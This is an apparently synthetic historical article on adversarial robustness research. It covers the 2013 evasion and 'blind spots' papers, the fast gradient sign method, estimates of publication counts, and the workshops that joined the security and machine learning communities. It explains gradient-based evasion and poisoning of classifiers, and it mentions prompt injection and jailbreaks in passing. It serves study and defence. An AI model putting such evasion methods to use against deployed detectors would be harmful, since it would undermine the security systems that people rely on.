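# How security and machine learning researchers came to share the study of adversarial robustness

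## Two research communities and one problem

Adversarial robustness is the study of how machine learning models behave when someone tries to make them fail. This could be a spammer who rewords an advertisement to get it past a filter, or a researcher who adds faint noise to a photograph to find out what an image classifier has learned. Computer security researchers came to the subject through spam and malicious software, and machine learning researchers followed some years later through a puzzle about image recognition. In 2013 a team from each field wrote down nearly the same mathematics while working on different problems.

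### Scores and gradients

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "legitimate" to an email, or "3" or "7" to a picture of a handwritten digit. The input is a list of numbers, which researchers call features. These might be counts of particular words in an email, or the 784 brightness values of a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image. Most classifiers compute a continuous score $g(x)$ for the input $x$, then apply a threshold to get the label. For example, a malware detector might label a file "malicious" if its score is zero or more and "legitimate" if it is below zero. When there are many labels, the classifier usually computes a score for each and outputs the label with the highest score.

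Training sets the parameters, the numbers inside the score function. A training algorithm takes labelled examples, uses a loss function to measure how badly the current parameters do on them, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. To find the adjustments, it computes a gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes.

An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient of the score with respect to the input. This gives the direction in which to change each pixel or word count and how strongly the score will respond. For a neural network, this takes little computation because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can also compute these.

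### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed or built to make a model get it wrong. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalled that he coined the term while helping to write one of the two 2013 papers, and conceded that researchers had never agreed on a definition. Under his own broad definition, the change need not be small or invisible, and the attempt need not succeed. Including failed attempts is useful because, if only successful ones counted, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

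An evasion attack targets a trained model through its inputs, as when a spammer disguises a message to get it past a filter. A poisoning attack happens earlier, through the training data. For example, a spammer might send spam stuffed with ordinary words. If the filter's owner trains it on those messages, it may start to block legitimate mail. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes an early attack of this sort.

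A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Many cases fall in between, and Goodfellow complained that authors used "black box" for different amounts of access. Even a black-box attacker usually knows something about the system. Biggio and Roli pointed out that anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its features are pixels and can guess what sort of pictures its owners trained it on.

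Most research on images limits the attacker to norm-bounded perturbations, which are changes to an input whose size is at most a fixed limit $\epsilon$. The attacker may replace $x$ with $x+\eta$ as long as $\|\eta\|\le\epsilon$. The $L_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel, the $L_2$ norm measures straight-line distance, the $L_1$ norm adds up the sizes of the changes, and $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ.

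Researchers limit how far an attacker may change an image largely to avoid a labelling problem. They need the correct label for each new image to tell whether a classifier got it right, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If the attacker must stay close to an image with a known label, researchers can assume that the label still holds. Goodfellow called this a toy game, useful for basic research but remote from most practical attacks. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made the same complaint about most papers proposing defences.

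Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. If a model classifies 990 of 1,000 clean images correctly, but only 400 after an attacker has altered them within a set limit, its accuracy is 99% and its robust accuracy is 40%. A stronger attack within the same limit could cause more errors, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker.

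### Who the two communities are

Security researchers study systems that somebody has a reason to break. Their four leading conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). A good result at these conferences is typically an attack that works under stated assumptions about the attacker, or a defence that survives an opponent who knows how it works. Security researchers expect opponents to respond. In the mid-2000s, for instance, spammers began to put their text inside images, where word-based filters could not read it. Filter designers added text recognition, and the spammers defeated it by covering the images in noise. This experience explains why *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), a short paper that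 broke a published defence, sets the strict standard that a defence must hold against future attacks as well as existing ones.

Machine learning researchers study how to get a model to learn from examples and then do well on new ones. They publish mainly at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), ICML and ICLR, and a good result has often been higher accuracy on a benchmark (a test set that many groups share) or a better explanation of why a method works. Researchers who use benchmarks assume that examples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each training and test example is drawn separately from the same source. If that holds, the error rate on the test set is a good estimate of the error rate in use. Goodfellow explained that an attacker violates both parts of the assumption. She chooses unusual inputs, which changes the distribution, and once she finds one that the model gets wrong,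 she can send it repeatedly, so the inputs are no longer independent. He also suggested that the field became interested late because, until about 2013, image classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary pictures that nobody found a deliberately produced mistake remarkable.

### Two papers from 2013

The security paper grew out of work on detecting malicious PDF files. Early in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov described a learning-based detector for such files and tried to evade it. Their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear classifier, and they guessed that the nonlinearity protected it. Researchers at the University of Cagliari suspected that the attack was too weak because it had been designed for linear classifiers. The two groups then collaborated on Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*.

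They put the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Take a malicious sample $x^0$ and look for the altered version $x^*$ that the detector scores as least malicious, without moving further than a distance $d_{\max}$:

$$x^*=\arg\min_x\; \hat g(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}.$$

Here $\hat g$ is the detector's score function, or the attacker's estimate of it. The attacker takes small steps down the gradient of the score, and whenever a step takes her past the permitted distance, she moves back to the limit. She keeps going after the label has flipped, because the defender can shift the threshold slightly to catch a sample that only just crosses it.

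Biggio and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, altering an image of a "3" until a linear classifier labelled it a "7". They capped the total change in grey level at 5,000, about 2.5% of the maximum possible for 784 pixels, and the altered image looked only weakly like a 7. Their main test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each described by how often certain keywords occurred in its structure. Deleting an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, so the attacker could only add keywords, a constraint that a limit on the total size of the change would not have captured. When a linear classifier was set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past it.

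Nonlinear classifiers were harder to evade, and neural networks at first seemed the hardest by far. This was because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary between the two labels, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. The team added a second term to the objective, minimising $\hat g(x)-\lambda\hat p(x)$, where $\hat p(x)$ estimates how common files like $x$ are among legitimate ones and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term. This pulled the search towards regions full of harmless files, and the networks became much easier to evade. In the attacks without the extra term, an attacker could do nearly as well using a copy of the detector, trained on 100 files labelled by querying the original. The team doubted that such classifiers could be relied on in security applications, and suggested training them to draw a tighter boundary around legitimate samples.

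The deep learning paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), came mostly from researchers at Google and New York University who wanted to understand what deep networks learn. In half of the paper, they tested whether single units inside a network carry more meaning than random combinations of units, and found no difference. In the other half, they looked for the smallest change to an image that would make the network assign it a label of their choosing. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers expected the search to visibly alter the background or the shape of the object, and were surprised when the changes were almost imperceptible.

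Their problem, for an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1 and a chosen wrong label $l$, was

$$\min_r\; \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m,$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $r$ the change. The condition $f(x+r)=l$ is awkward to handle directly, because a label jumps from one value to another and offers no slope to follow. They therefore replaced it with a penalty and minimised

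$$c\,\|r\|+\text{loss}_f(x+r,l),$$

still keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the network assigns $l$ with confidence, and the constant $c$ sets the price of distance. They solved this with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and searched over $c$ for the smallest change that still produced the wrong label. For a deep network the answer is an approximation, with no guarantee that a smaller change does not exist.

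Szegedy and colleagues called what they had found "blind spots" in the networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the altered images could look identical to the originals. The same altered image often fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the effect was unlikely to be a quirk of one training run. Simple linear classifiers had the weakness too. Training on adversarial examples helped somewhat, but producing each one took so much computation that the remedy was impractical at the time. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that deep networks succeed because they can represent very complicated functions, and that for the same reason they learn solutions that are hard to interpret and can have counter-intuitive properties.

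Biggio and colleagues fixed the distance and maximized the score, while Szegedy and colleagues fixed the label and minimized the distance. Biggio and Roli later argued that the difference matters because minimal changes measure how sensitive a model is, whereas a real attacker would use the full distance allowed to make the error as confident as possible. On their view, minimal changes support only a statement about the average case. That criticism is fair to a paper that reports an average distance, but less fair to the method, because someone who knew the exact minimal distance for each test image could compute the robust accuracy at any epsilon by counting the correctly classified images whose distance exceeds it. Their argument is stronger when the attacker works from a copy of the model, because an example that barely crosses the copy's boundary may well fail to cross the original's.

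### Why a small change can be enough

Some arithmetic, following an argument by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes away part of the mystery. Consider a linear classifier with score $g(x)=w\cdot x+b$: it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Suppose it has 784 inputs, one per pixel, each between 0 and 1, and that every weight is either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. The attacker may move each pixel by at most 0.1. To lower the score, she darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then contributes $-0.01\times0.1=-0.001$, and

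$$g(x+\eta)-g(x)=-784\times0.01\times0.1=-0.784.$$

(This assumes that every pixel is far enough from 0 and 1 to move the full 0.1.) An image with a score of 0.5 falls to $-0.284$ and changes label. Moving a single pixel by the same amount would have shifted the score by 0.001. If every pixel moved by that amount in a random direction, the effects would mostly cancel, and the score would typically shift by $0.001\times\sqrt{784}=0.028$, which is 28 times less than the attacker's shift. A classifier can therefore withstand ordinary noise and still fail against a deliberate change of the same size per pixel. The attacker's shift also grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and if the weights stayed the same size, the shift would be about 150.

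Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a linear model, a logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images, but 99% after they shifted each pixel by 0.25 in the direction that most increased the model's loss. People can still read digits altered that much. For neural networks, they proposed computing the gradient of the loss at the image and shifting each pixel by epsilon in the direction of the gradient's sign. This single step takes little computation and is now known as the fast gradient sign method. It raised one network's error on digits to 89.4%. They inferred that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

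The fast gradient sign method has held up better than the linear explanation for it. A typical deep network is made up of many linear pieces, and the explanation requires an image and its altered version to lie on roughly the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the boundaries between pieces and found many of them between the two images. The method's directions tended to cross more boundaries than random directions did. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for a linear classifier but at best a partial account of a deep network.

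### When the field began

Many papers date adversarial machine learning to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their work at ICLR. One survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), credits them with first discovering the phenomenon. Biggio and Roli call the 2014 date the field's "primary misconception" and put the start at 2004. That year, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter while leaving the message readable, and Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed the same soon after. In 2006, Marco Barreno and colleagues divided attacks on learning systems into those on training and those on the finished model. A NIPS workshop on the subject followed in 2007.

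In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of work, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) side with the earlier date and say the misconception is still "widespread". They support this with four citations, but one appears to be a mistake, because its number is the one they use elsewhere for Biggio and Roli, who argue against the misconception. They grant that the subject gained recognition across computing only from 2014.

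Biggio and Roli have a stake in the matter because they co-wrote one of the rival papers, but Goodfellow, who co-wrote the other, acknowledged that the security paper came out first. He described the two 2013 discoveries as concurrent and added that the earliest written trace he had of Szegedy's work was an email from 2012. Carlini (2018), known for breaking defences, put Biggio and colleagues at the top of his reading list for newcomers. The accounts still conflict on one smaller point. Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing that adversarial examples carry over from one model to another, while Biggio and Roli claim the first such experiment for their own paper.

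Research on attacks against learned classifiers in general dates from 2004 at the latest, as the spam papers show. The deep learning group later discovered that the best image classifiers of the day failed on changes nobody could see, and this drew many more researchers to the subject. Many of the newcomers did not know the older work, and Biggio and Roli list the results that these newcomers rediscovered. One was the method of attacking a copy of the model when the original's gradients are no use. Researchers used it to defeat a well-known defence for deep networks, some years after the PDF experiments had shown that a copy trained on 100 files was good enough for the attack.

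## How many papers there are, and how they are counted

The newcomers who missed the older work soon produced more papers than any of them could read. Estimates of the number of papers range from about 10,000 to more than 30,000 because they are based on different collections and different rules for what to include.

An early count comes from a workshop talk, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018). Evans, a security professor at the University of Virginia, charted the papers on "adversarial examples" that he found through Google Scholar and projected 1,241.5 of them for 2018. His data ran to 22 May, the 142nd day of the year, so he had evidently found 483 papers by then ($1241.5\times142/365=483$). The chart also shows the number 675. This is probably the total for 2017, because 675 papers by 22 May would have led to a projection of 1,735 for 2018. If so, Evans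 was projecting growth of 84% in one year.

Both figures are rough. The projection assumes that papers arrive evenly through the year, although authors tend to finish them for conference deadlines. Google Scholar normally searches full texts, so the count probably includes papers that mention adversarial examples only in passing.

### Carlini's list and its successor

Alongside his reading list for newcomers, Carlini kept a much longer one that was meant to include every paper on adversarial examples. The papers came from arXiv, a public archive where researchers post their work, usually before peer review. By late November 2019 he was giving the list's length as "1000+". In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers apparently from 2024, he spoke of "over nine thousand papers in ten years" and, more loosely, of almost 10,000. The list had 13,697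 papers when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to *New pages*, a notice from a research group at Waseda University in Tokyo.

Peter Lorenz keeps a similar list, *Adversrial Examples (Related Work)*, and credits Carlini with the idea. He includes a paper if it is mainly about adversarial examples or uses them extensively, whatever its quality. A program adds new papers, each with an estimated probability that it belongs, and Lorenz removes the mistakes about twice a week. Counts of the most recent entries on such a list will therefore tend to be too high until someone has checked them. Lorenz also warns that he may have missed some papers and that his borderline decisions may be inconsistent.

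A group at Waseda University continues Carlini's list automatically, using a classifier trained on his 13,697 entries. The classifier weights each word by how often it occurs in a paper and how rare it is elsewhere (a scheme called TF-IDF), then uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that the paper belongs on the list. Papers that score at least 40% go on the list. By 1 September 2026 the list held 2,806 papers posted since 15 September 2025, or about eight a day.

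The group reports an AUC of 0.998 on papers it held out from training. Given one paper that belongs and one that does not, the classifier scores the first higher 99.8% of the time. The share of listed papers that belong can be lower than that, because papers on the subject are rare. *Authors and titles for October 2025*, a listing on arXiv, has 15,237 computer science entries. Suppose that 240 of them belong and that the classifier finds them all, but also lets in 0.5% of the rest. The resulting list would include 75 papers that do not belong, almost a quarter of the total, and this is compatible with an AUC of 0.998.

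The count also depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 226 papers listed for August 2026, only 40 scored 90% or more and 77 scored 80% or more, so a cut-off of 80% would have reduced the month's count by two-thirds. Some of the doubtful entries look like mistakes, such as a paper on detecting SQL injection, an old way of breaking into databases through web forms, which scored 73%. Others concern attacks on models but not adversarial examples in Lorenz's sense. These include a paper on preventing people from copying a model by querying it, which scored 90%, and many on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read. Adding the 2,806 papers to Carlini's 13,697 gives 16,503, but the two counts probably follow somewhat different rules.

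A different filter gave a count close to Carlini's. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published defences, so it needed as many defence papers as possible. The team collected 612,495 arXiv papers from the previous ten years and used a simple classifier to narrow them to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. GPT-4o, a language model, then reduced these to 1,652 that might concern defences. Carlini was a member of the team, so this count supports his list less strongly than an independent count would.

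Survey articles cover only a small fraction of these papers. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted the attack papers cited by five surveys of adversarial examples. The most any of them cited was 94, less than 1% of the number of papers on Carlini's list.

### Counting by country

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers English-language articles on adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024. ETO's *introducing research almanac* explains that staff use several methods to label articles by topic in a large merged collection. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* explains how records from several databases, including arXiv, are merged. CSET compares their permanent identifiers, citations, abstracts, authors,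 titles and years, and treats records as one article when certain combinations match. A preprint and its journal version should therefore count once, though a paper whose title and abstract changed between versions might count twice.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Articles in the most-cited tenth | Most-cited articles as a share of the country's own |
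|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | +105% | 27% | 1,084 | 12% |
| United States | 6,064 | −9% | 18% | 854 | 14% |
| India | 3,848 | +395% | 12% | 181 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | +23% | 4% | 218 | 16% |
| Australia | 1,013 | +89% | 3% | 201 | 20% |
| Germany | 905 | −13% | 3% | 136 | 15% |
| Singapore | 641 | +119% | 2% | 139 | 22% |

The last column is calculated from the others. An article with authors in two countries counts for both, which helps explain why most of these countries have more than a tenth of their articles in the most-cited tenth. International teams may also attract more citations. India is the clear exception. Its output grew almost fivefold, but only 5% of its articles were in that group. This is not because the articles are recent, since ETO selects the most-cited tenth separately for each year.

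Nine of the ten organisations with the most articles are in China, and the tenth is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Companies publish far less, although the 2013 deep learning paper came partly from Google. The ten most productive companies, led by Microsoft with 140 articles, have at most 836 between them. Nvidia has only 32, but they average 239 citations each.

These tables do not state a world total, but the rounded percentages are enough to work one out. China's 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, so 8,984 articles imply a total between about 32,700 and 33,900. The American figures imply 32,800 to 34,700, and the Indian ones 30,800 to 33,500. Only a total between roughly 32,800 and 33,500 fits all three. The most-cited articles provide a check. China has 32% of them and the United States 26%, which together imply about 3,340, or a tenth of 33,400. (If ETO leaves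 articles with no recorded country out of its percentages, the true total is higher.)

### Why the totals disagree

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) counted papers only from the six leading venues in computer vision and machine learning, and found just over 400 in three years.

| Count | Where it looks | What it includes | Period | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
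| *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* | Six leading venues | Adversarial attacks and defences | Three years | 400+ |
| Evans | Google Scholar | "Adversarial examples" | 2018, projected | 1,241 |
| Waseda University | arXiv | Papers its classifier scores at 40% or more | September 2025 to September 2026 | 2,806 |
| *AutoAdvExBench* | arXiv | Papers possibly on adversarial examples | Ten years | Just over 10,000 |
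| Carlini's list | arXiv | Papers on adversarial examples | To September 2025 | 13,697 |
| ETO | Merged databases | Articles labelled adversarial machine learning | 2019–2024 | About 33,400, calculated |

ETO's total is 2.4 times Carlini's final figure, even though it covers fewer years. It is 3.3 times his figure of almost 10,000 from about 2024, which is a fairer comparison because the two counts end at nearly the same time.

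Part of the gap must come from papers that never reach arXiv. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reviewed more than 80 papers on attacks through training data and found over 65% of them on arXiv. If the same proportion held for the whole subject, a complete list would be about one and a half times as long as an arXiv list, with roughly 15,000 papers in 2024. But this is a small sample of papers that the reviewers thought worth reading, and the proportion could easily be lower among the thousands they did not choose.

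Scopus, a commercial database, includes a literature that an arXiv list might largely miss. *A bibliometric study toward quantitative research assessment of security of machine learning* (Paracha and Arshad, 2024) used Scopus to count research on the security of machine learning from 2000 to 2023, and more than 90% of the publications it reports were in journals. Machine learning researchers publish their main results at conferences, so a count dominated by journals covers a rather different group of authors.

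The rest of the gap, a factor of about two, comes from the breadth of the topic and from errors in the labels. Adversarial machine learning includes poisoning and other attacks that need not involve adversarial examples. An automatic label might also pick up papers on generative adversarial networks, a method of producing images that has little in common with the subject besides the word "adversarial". It is unclear how often this happens. ETO's *Documentation* for a related product warns that its subject labels are imprecise and that such subjects have no objectively correct boundaries.

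Carlini's total is the better estimate of the number of papers specifically about adversarial examples, though it is probably somewhat low. ETO's figure is more useful for comparing countries because ETO labels every country's papers the same way, though its restriction to English will undercount China more than the United States.

### A rising share or a rising tide

Machine learning as a whole grew fast in the same years. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that the number of papers in arXiv's machine learning category increased tenfold between 2015 and 2020, an average of 58% a year. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that growth accelerated after 2015 in all five parts of AI research it studied, and attributed this to deep learning, more data and public datasets. A growing count of adversarial example papers could therefore reflect only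 the growth of the field as a whole.

That explanation fails for the early years, when research on adversarial examples must have grown considerably faster than machine learning as a whole. If it had grown only at the field's rate of 58% a year, counting back from Evans's 1,241 papers for 2018 would give $1241/1.58^4\approx200$ papers in 2014. That is hard to believe, because Szegedy and colleagues had only just presented their paper at a conference that year, and Goodfellow and colleagues were still working out a fast way to produce the examples.

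The field's share of papers seems to have levelled off more recently. *AutoAdvExBench*'s filter kept about 1.6% of 612,495 papers from a ten-year period. The paper describes these as almost all of arXiv, but the total is too small for that and fits computer science better. Waseda's list has averaged 244 papers a month, which is also 1.6% of the computer science entries for October 2025. The exact match is partly luck, because the two filters differ and one month may not be typical. But if the share were still climbing steeply, it should now be well above the ten-year average.

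The decline of 9% in the United States points the same way, and so does the number of publications on attacks against models that work with tables of data, such as bank records. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of these attacks, found that the number increased steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then began to stabilise. The Waseda list suggests that some of the growth has moved to newer targets, since many of its entries for August 2026 concern language models, software agents and robots.

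### Explanations for the early rise

The deep learning boom explains why there were more people and models, but not why a growing share of those people chose this subject. A change in publishing habits cannot easily explain the rising share either. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) found that the average time between machine learning preprints fell from 11 days in 1994 to about half an hour in 2019. Some of those papers would once have gone only to a journal or conference, so an arXiv count can rise without anyone doing more research. But the habit of posting preprints spread throughout machine learning, so it would have inflated the total as well as the number of adversarial example papers.

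Counts that do not rely on arXiv alone also show growth. China's output in ETO's data doubled, and Paracha and Arshad report a 40% increase in Scopus publications around 2021 and 2022, although the periods they compare appear to overlap. Preprints may have had a more direct effect by shortening the research cycle. Someone who reads a new defence the day it appears can publish an attack on it within weeks, long before a conference would have published the defence.

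The ease of doing this research better explains the rising share. In his talk, Carlini pointed out that anyone who can train a model can also attack it, because both use gradients. A graduate student with a trained image classifier therefore already has most of what she needs for a paper. Carlini contrasted this with ordinary compiled software, where people have to find bugs one by one because there is no gradient to follow.

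Papers cluster where attacks take the least work, as we would expect if effort influences what researchers study. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* found that even at general machine learning venues, most work on the subject used vision models. An altered image is still an image, and if the change is small, nobody has to label it again. Malware takes more work because altering a file can stop it from doing harm. Evans's group evaded PDF malware detectors by repeatedly mutating malicious files, and had to open each candidate in a vulnerable copy of Adobe Reader, inside a virtual machine, to check that it still did harm. The preference for images only suggests that effort matters, though, because image recognition was also where deep learning had its first great successes and where the standard benchmarks were.

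Public code further reduced the work involved, because a newcomer can run a standard attack from a library without writing it herself. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) lists two free libraries of attacks and defences, CleverHans and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, as resources for researchers. However, programmers tend to build libraries for subjects that already have users, so the libraries may be as much a result of the growth as a cause of it. Counting the papers that use them would not show how many of those papers people would have written anyway.

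## Conferences and workshops where the two communities met

In computer science, a paper usually counts as a publication only once a conference has accepted it. The programme chairs recruit reviewers, who decide which papers are new and convincing enough to accept. For a paper on attacking a learned classifier, it matters a good deal whether those reviewers work in security or in machine learning.

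A workshop is a smaller meeting, usually a day long, that runs alongside a conference and draws on its audience. Some workshops publish proceedings, and a paper that appears there counts as published, but authors can send work from other workshops to a conference later. The Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), a joint conference that began in 2023, has a typical rule. IEEE, the engineering association that runs it, bars papers that authors have already published or are submitting at the same time to a workshop with proceedings, but allows preprints and talks.

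### Early workshops, 2007 to 2012

The 2007 workshop *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security* brought security problems to NIPS, a machine learning conference. In the abstract, the organisers pointed to the spread of spam, viruses and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). They warned that attackers tamper with training data and change their techniques to defeat new systems, and they wanted to find out whether machine learning could work well under such conditions. They also hoped to start a dialogue between security and machine learning researchers and to interest more of the NIPS audience in security.

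The journal *Machine Learning* then planned a special issue on the subject and encouraged the workshop's participants to contribute. In the call for papers, *CfP: MLJ Special Issue "Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments"*, the editors asked how much effort an attacker needs to evade a classifier, how well defences work in practice, and how much they reduce accuracy.

Security researchers began hosting a regular meeting in October 2008, when AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security, first ran alongside the CCS conference. The ACM, the computing society behind both, publishes AISec's proceedings. The first programme, listed in the computer science bibliography dblp as *1st AISecCCS 2008*, included papers on a new kind of captcha and a system that learns users' privacy preferences, as well as a position paper by Marco Barreno and seven colleagues on open problems in the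 security of machine learning.

The early programmes included little work on attacks against learning systems. In ACM's *AISec '09* (2009), the organisers wrote that they wanted more collaboration between the two communities, but only one of the ten accepted papers, on measuring the security of a learning method, dealt mainly with attacks on the learner. The others used learning to catch botnets or malware, or covered subjects such as captchas and privacy on social networks.

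AISec stayed small while the subject grew. It received 20 submissions in 2008, 17 in 2013 and 38 in 2016, and it never accepted more than 12 in the years for which the ACM gives figures. The acceptance rate fell from 59% in 2013 to 28% in 2018, when the committee accepted 9 of 32 submissions. Even if all 32 had been about adversarial examples, they would have been less than 3% of the 1,241 papers Evans projected for that year, so most of the new authors must have been sending their work elsewhere.

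The September 2012 workshop was held at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre that invites groups of researchers to live and work there for about a week. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* lists four organisers. Anthony Joseph and Doug Tygar, of Berkeley, had co-written the AISec position paper with Barreno. Pavel Laskov was at Tübingen and Fabio Roli at Cagliari, and their groups wrote the paper on evading PDF malware detectors together the following year. The workshop may not have started that collaboration, since people who organise a meeting together usually know each other already.

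In a report with the same title, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues described 22 invited talks on subjects from game theory to digital forensics. Participants also split into working groups on using learning for security, securing the learning itself, and future applications. In a manifesto after the meeting, Joseph and colleagues called for formal methods with provable security guarantees and listed areas outside traditional computer security where similar problems might arise. They included computer vision chiefly because of biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces or fingerprints. A little over a year later, Szegedy and colleagues reported blind spots in classifiers of ordinary photographs.

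### Workshops after the rise of deep learning

By 2017 adversarial learning had attracted military funders. The US Army Research Office held a workshop on it at Stanford that September. Evans's talk there, *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces* (2017), covered both images and malware.

Evans presented feature squeezing, a method for detecting adversarial images. It runs a classifier on an image and on simplified copies, for instance with fewer shades of grey, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. On handwritten digits it caught 98% of successful adversarial examples, with false alarms on fewer than 4% of clean images. But he also reported an attack presented at a security workshop the month before. The attackers had added the detector's test to their optimisation problem and succeeded on 64% of digits when any wrong label counted as success.

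For malware, he described retraining his group's PDF detector on files that had evaded it. After two rounds, its false alarm rates on two sets of harmless files had risen from zero to 85% and 53%, which would make it useless in an office. His closing questions included whether classifiers would ever meet the standards of cryptography, and whether malicious PDFs had become the malware researcher's equivalent of handwritten digits, presumably meaning an easy test that everyone uses.

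The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy added a workshop on deep learning and security in May 2018, where Evans (2018) and Goodfellow gave keynotes. The organisers were still inviting people from both fields in 2023. That year's programme, IEEE's *6th Deep Learning Security*, lists among its speakers Lorenzo Cavallaro, a security researcher at University College London, and Eric Wong, who wrote his thesis on robustness to adversarial examples under Zico Kolter, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon.

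In the abstract for *Towards Trustworthy ML*, a 2020 workshop at ICLR, the organisers wrote that much of the work on security and privacy concentrated on problems that were mathematically convenient but "hard to translate to the threats that target real-world systems". Security researchers might have been expected to make the same complaint. Norm-bounded perturbations, which Goodfellow had called a toy game, are the obvious example of such problems. The organisers therefore invited unconventional ideas, even those with weaker guarantees than established methods.

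They also invited researchers in privacy, fairness and ethics, because they thought all these fields studied how stable a model is. Adversarial examples depend on how a model responds to a changed input, and privacy depends on how it responds to changed training data. If adding one person's record noticeably changes the model, an attacker may be able to learn something about that person. The mathematics of the two problems can differ considerably, but SaTML later brought together nearly the same subjects.

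The Machine Learning and Security Workshop's *Call for Papers* also promised to bring together experts from both communities and plan joint work. The NIPS organisers had a similar aim in 2007. That organisers kept announcing this aim suggests that most security and machine learning researchers were not yet working together.

More recently, attacks on models have appeared in workshops with broader themes. The *List of accepted papers* for SoLaR, a NeurIPS workshop on socially responsible language models, includes an invited talk by Kolter on the robustness of large language models and a paper on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Other speakers talked about law and culture. Some organisers have also moved between the two communities' workshops. Nicole Nichols of Palo Alto Networks, who gave a keynote on AI agents at ACM's AISec in October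 2025, had earlier co-chaired an ICML workshop on machine learning for cybersecurity.

### The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning

The US National Science Foundation supported a longer collaboration than a day-long workshop allows through the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, a project in its cybersecurity programme. *The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (McDaniel, Hasan and colleagues, 2022), a poster for a meeting of the programme's grant holders, lists the project's disciplines as security, machine learning, statistics and theory. Patrick McDaniel and Amy Hasan were at Penn State, and the other members came from five universities. Dan Boneh (Stanford) is a cryptographer, Somesh Jha (Wisconsin) and Evans (Virginia) come from security, and Percy Liang (Stanford), Kamalika Chaudhuri (UC San Diego) and Jacob Steinhardt (Berkeley) come from machine learning.

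One of the centre's results shows why the combination is useful. Features of network traffic depend on one another, so a record cannot have a thousand packets and no bytes. An attack that changes each feature independently can easily produce a record that no real traffic could generate. McDaniel and colleagues found that up to 80% of the adversarial examples from leading attacks broke rules of this kind. When they forced the invalid examples to obey the rules, they recovered up to 34% of the model's accuracy. Both figures are maximums, so typical effects may be smaller. Still, robust accuracy in such a domain can look worse than it is if nobody checks that the attacks are possible.

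The poster also gave building a community of researchers as a goal. It listed a conference that was still eight months away among the centre's contributions.

### SaTML

Nicolas Papernot announced the conference, SaTML, on a machine learning mailing list in May 2022, with McDaniel and himself as chairs of the programme committee (Papernot 2022, *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*). McDaniel had supervised Papernot's doctorate at Penn State. By then Papernot belonged to both communities. ACM SIGSAC's *AISec Proceedings* (2018) lists him as that year's keynote speaker, and Trust AI Deep Indaba's *Keynote Announcement* (2023) describes him as an associate chair of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and an area chair of NeurIPS.

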